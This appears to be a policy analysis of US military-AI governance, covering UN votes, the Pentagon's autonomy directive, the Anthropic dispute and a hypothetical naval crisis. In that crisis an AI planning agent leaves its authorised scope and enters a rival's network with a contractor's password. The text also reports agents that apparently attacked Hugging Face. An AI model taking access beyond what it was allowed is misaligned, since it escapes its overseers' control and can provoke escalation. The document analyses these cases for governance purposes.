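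In autumn 2025, American delegates told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that their country was the "gold standard" for using AI. As evidence, the United States' *Explanation of vote* cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and claims that no other military adopted either sooner. The delegates did not mention the Declaration, the only text in which Washington had persuaded more than fifty other governments to accept similar practices.

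On 1 December 2025, the United States voted against all three General Assembly resolutions that dealt with AI in armed forces, including one on military AI whose predecessor it had supported a year earlier. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed all three, according to the United Nations record. The resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 and the one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. Britain and France opposed only the third, on nuclear command.

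The resolution on autonomous weapons deals with escalation more directly than the CCW text. It raises concerns including miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and an arms race, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The United States voted against the resolution's successor in October 2026 as well. It is unclear how the United States voted on any new texts about military AI or nuclear command that autumn.

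The American delegates' main reason for opposing the resolution on military AI in 2025 was that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They feared that the resolution would start a "global governance regime" over a critical technology and over American troops. This fear seems out of proportion to the text itself, whose main practical effect was to convene three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the United States did not attend. But it is reasonable to worry about where such exchanges can lead, because the CCW's work on autonomous weapons also began with informal meetings, in 2014, and twelve years later the parties told their expert group to produce an instrument.

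The same reason does not explain the decision to stay out at A Coruña in February 2026. The delegates had welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", and REAIM is outside the UN and its 2026 text was not binding. Waldersee reported no American explanation. Washington may have disliked the text's detailed suggestions about national practice, such as audit trails and certification. Or it may have been wary of international statements on AI in general. It had also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit a year earlier, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

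### The American case against a treaty

American opposition to a treaty goes back at least to Trump's first term. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the CCW group, argued that the law of war already provides "a robust and coherent system of regulation" for weapons. The Biden administration also rejected a binding agreement in December 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. According to Breaking Defense, the United States feared that a treaty would hobble useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it.

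The present administration set out its case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, shortly before the Review Conference. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it proposed that the expert group work on a non-binding instrument for five more years, roughly until the following Review Conference. The parties agreed on two years and left the instrument's legal status open.

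The paper's first argument is that governments can adopt voluntary rules quickly and update them as technology and military practice change. The Political Declaration, which won its first endorsements within months, supports this. But its later history shows how quickly a government can lose interest in a voluntary text. A rival deciding whether to trust an American promise about autonomous boats has to consider whether the next president will keep it.

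The administration also wants to avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to countries that ratify a treaty. A voluntary text also covers only its supporters, but differences between legal duties cause more trouble in a coalition than differences between promises. If a treaty barred the French navy but not the American one from using a type of boat, French officers might have to refuse to take part in a joint patrol.

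In the same paper, the administration argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. It concludes that slowing "responsible innovation" would work against the Convention's humanitarian purpose. The claim about civilian risk is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a bus and turn away. But it relies on what states report about their own practice, and it does not address escalation.

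The US position in the expert group has changed somewhat. In its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation urged the group to catalogue risks, and measures against them, in the "design, development, testing, and deployment" of these weapons. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pressed for cuts to the group's final report, and the passages removed included references to design and development.

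### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under the 2023 version, engineers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. An officer who decides where an autonomous boat goes, when it is active and what it may fire at could meet the requirement.

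The 2023 directive is stricter on unintended engagements. It requires realistic testing, and it requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. These rules resemble some of the clauses dropped from the CCW report in September 2026. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays the same comparison from the Washington Post.

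Washington already follows rules similar to the ones it cut from the international text. It may object to other states holding it to rules that it is content to set for itself, or it may have expected to change its own rules and wanted to keep that option open. No official has given the second reason, but the Pentagon was revising the directive that same month.

The existing directive also leaves a gap that matters in the strait example. One exception to its senior reviews covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided that a person supervises the weapons and they attack only equipment. A patrol boat that returns fire on other uncrewed boats within a second might qualify. If so, the directive would not require senior officials to review the risk that the boat mistakes a flare for a shot.

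In June 2026 Trump ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few instructions about the directive's content. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The senior reviews are an obvious candidate for removal, though the memorandum does not mention them.

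The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, IANS reported. It does not appear to have published one since, so the 2023 rules remain the latest public version. It may have issued an update privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine, the procedures the armed forces use to decide what to fire at. Officials approved a revision of that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

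| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Trump's memorandum (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" | AI must respect the chain of command; commanders remain accountable |
| Preventing mistakes | Realistic testing; minimise failures that could cause unintended engagements | Calls for ethical guidelines but supplies none | AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
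| Public access | Published | Not released | Published, with a classified annex to follow |

The doctrine contains the clearest sign of a change in thinking about human judgement. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as humans initiating actions, and predicts a shift towards AI initiating them under human supervision. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter does not order these changes, and it also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on several years of exercises and war games.

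A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Whether the second claim is true depends on what counts as AI, because the United States has for decades had air defences with automatic modes that can choose and engage incoming missiles without modern machine learning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed how little people agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again.

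Trump's memorandum uses the words "human oversight" only once, to criticise competitors who disregard it, and never uses "human judgment". But it covers loss of control in ways the international texts do not. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which comes close to describing alignment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and tells agencies to prioritise research on both. It also defines reliability, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", three months before the word "reliable" was dropped from the CCW report. The definition sets no acceptable error rate, so it would not have fully answered the objection that the word has no agreed meaning in law, but it would have given negotiators a starting point.

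The memorandum may also have weakened an American commitment on nuclear weapons. It rescinds a 2024 national security memorandum by President Biden "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The prohibition covered warning software as well as the launch. Congress's 2024 provision remains law, but it covers only the execution of the decision. Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, and either that policy or the classified annex may restore the prohibition. Until a public document does so, the wider American commitment depends on the 2022 statements.

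### Faster fielding and weaker oversight

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, arguing in its strategy that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he wants to shift spending from expensive conventional weapons to cheap autonomous ones. The main argument for this is the war in Ukraine, where by one estimate drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties.

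Under a memo of 30 November, the new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon should send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority. The command's official mission is to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. The mission includes nothing about preventing accidents, though the command will still have to follow the directive.

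A command meant to field large numbers of autonomous weapons will probably also increase encounters with other navies' boats. Its error rates would then have to fall just to keep the danger constant, as in the earlier model of two navies.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence of how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. These results come from KJZZ's *The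 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story about the GAO's October report.

The GAO's sample of ten projects is small, given that the Pentagon has more than 300. Even if the sample had been random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The staffing figures are clearer evidence of a problem. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had only three in post by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the vacancies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a departmental instruction. The directive does have that force, which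 makes it more important.

A dispute with the AI company Anthropic raised the question of who sets limits on military AI. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not want to use the model for either purpose but insisted on being free to use it for anything lawful. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that the military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

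Trump's June memorandum largely settled the principle in the Pentagon's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. An elected government has a strong claim to make these decisions, and a navy cannot rely on software that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But the memorandum makes the government's own rules, chiefly the directive, the main limit on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The developer also can no longer shut down a misbehaving model on its own initiative, so the armed forces need a reliable way to do it themselves.

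### Critics and allies

Campaigners object mainly to the American veto on a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Newsweek that about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, while her organisation counts 130 in favour. Campaigners warn that without a treaty, battlefield practice will set the rules. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that weaker rules would probably mean more civilian harm, less accountability and faster automation of war, according to IANS. These criticisms would apply almost equally to the Biden administration, which also refused to negotiate a treaty. The loss of the Declaration and of American support for REAIM is a separate problem for governments that wanted Washington to lead and were content with voluntary rules.

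Some of those governments hesitated at A Coruña, and delegates attributed their hesitation to strain between Washington and its European allies. RSIS traces that strain partly to fears in early 2026 that the United States would annex Greenland, and partly to disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of American technology companies. No ally has publicly said that it stayed away because Washington did, but a government that feared annoying Trump would have had good reason not to say so.

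General Assembly votes suggest that American influence has limits. No other NATO member joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, though Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons. Türkiye then endorsed the A Coruña text and Poland did not, so the two do not fit a simple pattern of following Washington. Poland, which borders Russia and has already left the mine-ban treaty, may have its own reasons to avoid commitments on weapons.

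Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans agrees with the Trump administration that Russia and China are moving fast, but he told Reuters that this makes it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Allies that share his view can follow the REAIM texts without the United States, but most of them plan to fight alongside American forces. The United States accepted NATO's six principles for AI, including "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and cannot change them without the other allies' consent. If the revised directive drops the similar wording on human judgement, American officers in a NATO headquarters will have two standards for the same weapon.

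## What would each text require in the same crisis, and could anyone check?

None of the military AI texts would oblige a government to tell its rival that a shot had been a mistake. Applying them all to an invented crisis shows where that matters. Outsiders could check very little of what the texts do require, so the measures most likely to help are those that work without inspection, such as rules for encounters at sea, hotlines, and governments' reviews of their own forces.

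The crisis involves two nuclear-armed states, A and B. A has accepted the same commitments as Britain: the CCW, NATO's AI strategy, the Political Declaration, all three REAIM texts and the 2022 Western promise on nuclear decisions. B's commitments are closer to China's. It belongs to the CCW and endorsed the mild 2023 REAIM text, but not the two later ones. It has also affirmed with A, in the words used in Lima, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few real pairs of rivals have accepted this much.

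### The boat fires

In peacetime, one of A's uncrewed patrol boats is operating in international waters off B's coast. A coastguard cutter from B sends up a flare. The boat's software misclassifies the flare as gunfire, and the boat fires on the cutter, killing four of its crew.

The rules that bind A here are old. The UN Charter forbids force against another state, and under the general law of state responsibility A is responsible for what its navy does, whether an officer or a program chose the target. A would claim an honest mistake, and lawyers disagree about how far that would excuse it. These rules help settle blame and compensation, usually long after the crisis.

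The CCW adds no duty, because it has no protocol on autonomous weapons. The elements that its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, agreed in September 2026 have no legal force of their own, and Türkiye said so on the record before joining the consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Under the group's December 2025 draft, A should have limited the patrol in time and area and kept the boat inside "a defined perimeter". A did so, and the cutter was inside the perimeter.

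The draft would also have A investigate incidents that may violate humanitarian law. Whether this one qualifies depends partly on whether B's coastguard is civilian or military. If the cutter is a police vessel, A has killed civilians. But China's coastguard has been under military command since 2018, and if B's is too, A's lawyers may conclude that the boat hit a military target and there is nothing to investigate.

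A's voluntary promises go further. Under the Political Declaration and NATO's principles, A's navy should have tested the boat rigorously and kept the ability to step in if it did something unintended. The 2026 REAIM text also invites the governments that endorsed it to keep audit trails and to consider "digital forensics" and after-action reviews. With good records, A could establish within an hour or two that nobody had shot at its boat.

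A would then have no duty to tell B. The REAIM paragraph on "incident reporting" names no recipient and is among the national recommendations, so A's navy would presumably report to A's defence ministry. The only clause about contacting a rival invites states to consider crisis-communication arrangements, and A has considered them but has none with B.

### B's software raises the alarm

A expects retaliation, so as a precaution it sends its missile submarines to sea early and moves bombers to spare airfields. A program in B's warning centre combines satellite pictures, intercepted radio traffic and ship movements, and classifies A's moves as preparation for a nuclear strike.

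B complies with the Lima sentence because its president will make any decision to launch. But the sentence does not cover the program that is about to brief him.

The 2022 promise and the 2024 REAIM text cover the error in B's software, since both extend human control to actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. But A accepted those texts and B did not. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 calls for human control and oversight of the whole command system in every state, but it is not binding, and B, like China, abstained.

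A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow would suit this moment better. It requires each to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Such a call from B would give A a chance to explain its submarines. But the duty concerns objects that sensors detect, so it might not cover a program's inference from ship movements. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent agreement.

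### A's planning agent leaves its scope

A decides to bring its boats home, and its fleet staff assign an AI agent to plan the withdrawal, authorising it to use A's own ships and networks. The agent needs to know whether B's vessels will block the route, so it uses a contractor's password to enter B's port network, which shares a communications link with B's early-warning radars. B's technicians notice the intrusion, and B's generals have good reason to think that A is disabling the radars before a strike. The European Leadership Network (2026), a London-based group of former officials and experts, warned in a statement on nuclear safeguards that cyberattacks could disrupt early-warning systems.

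The CCW elements do not apply because the agent is not a weapon, and the Lima sentence does not apply because nobody has yet taken a nuclear decision. A's promises under the Political Declaration and NATO's strategy do apply. Under them, the agent should have had a well-defined use, and its supervisors should be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour. But they cannot respond until they notice it, and in July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

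The 2026 REAIM text comes closest to describing the problem. It invites states to recognise the need to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" in their risk assessments, and to anticipate advances that may "outpace assurance methods", including artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. State A could satisfy both invitations with a paragraph in a risk assessment.

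The law on state responsibility is again firmer than the rules on prevention. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their instructions, and a navy that runs an agent can hardly disown the agent's actions. B may therefore treat the intrusion as A's act. A's foreign minister denies it in good faith, because the fleet has told him that nobody ordered it.

| Text | Whom it commits, and how | The boat fires | B's warning software | A's agent |
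|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter and state responsibility | Both, as law | A may not use force and must make amends | B may use force only in self-defence | A answers for the intrusion |
| CCW elements, 2026 | Both accepted them; no legal force | Limits on area, time and number of engagements, as far as they survived | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lima sentence | Both, as a political statement | Nothing | A human must decide on any launch | Nothing |
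| 2022 promise | A only, as a promise | Nothing | Would cover the software if B had joined | Nothing, unless it informs a nuclear decision |
| REAIM, 2024 | A only, as an endorsement | Human judgement and control over the use of force | Would cover the software if B had joined | Appropriate human involvement |
| REAIM, 2026 | A only, as an endorsement | Audit trails, incident reporting; consider crisis communication | Would ask B to keep human judgement in charge | Consider emergent behaviours |
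| Political Declaration and NATO strategy | A only, as promises | Testing, and a way to step in | Nothing for B | Defined uses; detect and respond |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Addressed to all; not binding | Nothing | Human control and oversight of the whole system | Only if it is part of nuclear command |

### What an outsider could see

After the crisis, each government may want proof that the other keeps people in control of its weapons. American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's missiles, which worked because missiles are large and take months to build. Human control is harder to inspect because a single setting may determine whether a boat needs an officer's approval to fire, and an update could change that setting after the inspection.

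The boat's reaction time can show that no officer was consulted, but not that one was. If it returns fire half a second after the flare, it cannot have waited for an order, because an officer at a remote console needs several seconds to look, decide and send one. If it fires after ten seconds, it may have waited for an order, or its programmers may have written in a ten-second pause.

Nuclear command is harder still to check, because there is almost no behaviour to watch. A government that showed a rival how a warning reaches its president would also reveal where to jam that warning and how to fake one. Even a government that keeps its promise therefore has good reason to refuse inspection, so a rival can infer nothing from a refusal. Verifying the launch rule would also leave much of the danger in place. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su,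 Wan and colleagues, 2025) assesses nuclear command alongside AI's effect on a state's confidence that it could strike back and the effect of AI-enabled conventional weapons.

Full access to the control room might not settle the matter either, because the person at the console may approve whatever the machine proposes. Suppose a share e of the proposed strikes are wrong, and the officer catches a share c of those and approves everything else. The chance that he approves all of n proposals is:

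P(no rejections in n proposals) = (1 − e × c)ⁿ

If 2% of proposals are wrong, an officer who never really looks will approve every proposal, right or wrong. A diligent officer who catches 90% of the errors will still approve 100 proposals in a row about 16% of the time, and that chance falls to 5% only when the run reaches about 165. A quicker test is to slip in some absurd targets and see whether the officer rejects them. Armed forces could easily do this to their own officers, and they would learn more from it than from any clause about appropriate human involvement. It's hard to imagine a government allowing a rival's inspector to do it.

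Sealed records might help after an incident. Jürgen Altmann, who warned of escalation between autonomous systems, developed this idea with the physicist Mark Gubrud. The weapon and its control station record each engagement, and software computes a short code from the record. The state immediately deposits the code, which doesn't reveal the record's contents, with an outside body. If a dispute arises, the state opens that one record, and the other side checks that it still produces the same code.

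In the crisis between A and B, the record would show that no order to fire had reached the boat, which is what A's minister wants to prove. It could not rule out that someone had given an order by another route, or that A had falsified the record from the start. B might still find the record more convincing than a telephone call, because A would have lodged the code before it knew there was anything to hide.

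### Rules for encounters

UNIDIR (2023) considers a blanket ban on military AI unrealistic and recommends confidence-building measures instead, partly to avoid inadvertent escalation. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, similarly describes such measures as a Cold War method that has returned because treaties have become hard to conclude.

Horowitz and Scharre modelled their proposed autonomous incidents agreement on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement bars warships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires them to keep clear enough to avoid collisions and to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals.

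American naval officials said that dangerous encounters became much rarer after the agreement. The first serious test came in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and neither fired. This is encouraging, but the two governments signed the agreement in the same week as their first major nuclear arms treaty, when relations were improving anyway, so nobody can tell how much of the calm at sea was due to the rules. The agreement failed when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

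The agreement also has a gap for uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an uncrewed American aircraft over the Black Sea, and the aircraft was destroyed. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the Russian pilot's conduct, which included dumping fuel and flying in front of the aircraft, would have broken the agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the incident did not escalate further.

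An agreement between A and B could close that gap by treating uncrewed craft the same as other ships and aircraft. It could also cover craft that no human is steering, which the 1972 text had no need to do. A light or radio signal could show that a boat is operating autonomously, so the cutter's captain would know to keep his distance and not use his flares. Governments would need to decide whether the signal is compulsory and what happens when a damaged boat cannot send it. A navy may object that the signal also shows an opponent which boats to provoke or deceive. That objection is strong in wartime but much weaker on a peacetime patrol, when the navy wants other ships to stay away.

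No two governments are known to have signed such an agreement. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published the proposal, have since drafted more detailed rule sets for uncrewed craft. In a workshop paper quoted in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, they argued that even adversaries have agreed on such rules during earlier periods of tension and military innovation. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for acting now, because the technology is mature enough for armies to use but its final form is not yet settled. It adds that the UN's civil aviation agency is working on model regulations for uncrewed aircraft, which might supply some of the vocabulary.

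According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart wants the United States and its allies to adopt the rules even if China refuses. His reason is that both countries plan to fill the western Pacific with uncrewed craft. But if only A follows the rules, it still has no agreed way to explain a mistake to B. CNAS (2024) treats unilateral declarations as possible first steps towards full rule sets, but warns that a declaration alone does not create a norm. It says norms grow out of a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which takes repeated contact between the two navies.

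### Hotlines and notice of tests

The clearest success for a hotline came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the new hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have suspected that the United States was joining the war. A needs to send a similar message when its submarines leave port.

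China's refusal to take a call about its balloon in 2023 had a precedent. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority, although the two militaries had signed an agreement on maritime consultations three years earlier. A crisis can also pass without a call. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. According to press reports it did not use the military hotline, and it took two days to admit the accident publicly, yet Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile killed nobody and Pakistani officers could see that it was flying alone, so the incident was less dangerous than a launch of ten missiles would have been.

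That accident also fell outside a 2005 agreement under which India and Pakistan notify each other of missile tests, because the agreement covers only planned launches of ballistic missiles. Advance notice otherwise has a good record, and China told the United States before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But the message has to be passed on. Norway announced a research rocket launch weeks before it took place in January 1995, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

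A notice about autonomous boats would need to give B more than a date and a firing area. An updated program may make the boats behave differently on an ordinary patrol, so a useful notice would state that their rules for returning fire had changed. No military AI text calls for this, and the planned US–China channel is for reporting AI incidents after they happen.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways someone could use a weapon by mistake or without authority. This suits a field where governments cannot inspect one another, because a review is worth doing even if no rival believes the result.

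For the latest American review, Congress required the Pentagon to charter an independent body to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* records that the work ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. The Initiative is an American non-profit that helped to secure the review and promotes similar ones abroad. There is some evidence that such reviews lead to changes. A review in the early 1990s is generally credited with the coded locks that American missile submarines received later that decade.

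Since 2023 NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but interest falls short of a commitment. A 2026 statement on the NTI website urged the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to jointly endorse fail-safe measures around the treaty's review conference that spring. It stressed that such measures need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". The conference ended without consensus.

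Jaffery (2026) argues for a Chinese review. American officials complain that China's nuclear forces are entirely opaque, and he expects a review to ease that complaint a little while arms control talks are stalled, though he does not see it as a substitute for them. If China announced a review without revealing what it found, other countries would learn something about its priorities but very little about its warning software.

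The crisis between A and B suggests what reviewers should check now. They could feed B's warning program recordings of A's past exercises and precautionary alerts and count how often it reports an attack. They could also ask whether the port network needs a link to the radars, and whether the briefing officer can see the raw data behind the program's conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that specialists at a February roundtable saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command, and also considered how AI might lower nuclear risks. A review could test both ideas on the same system, but it could not show that A's own review had been as thorough.

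### Comparing how weapons are tested

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS encourages states to exchange legal review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The 2026 REAIM text adds methods for assessing risk. Neither text calls for test results, let alone source code and training data, which Türkiye does not want to be obliged to share.

A and B could exchange useful information without sharing code or training data. A's engineers want to know what B's flares look like on an infrared camera at night, in rain and at different distances. B could supply recordings of its own flares, searchlights and gunnery, and A could do the same for its vessels. Both governments would gain, because each wants the other's boats to recognise a harmless signal. They could also compare how many trials they had held and in what conditions, without revealing how the software works.

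B might supply misleading recordings that teach A's boats to ignore an attack. A could guard against this by using B's recordings only to test its software, never to train it, and by comparing them with footage from its own ships. It would still have to trust B's account of how often each signal is used, but navies already accept that kind of uncertainty when they rely on one another's charts and radio calls. Exchanging flare recordings is a modest step for two governments that cannot agree on what "human control" means, and it directly affects whether the boat fires.
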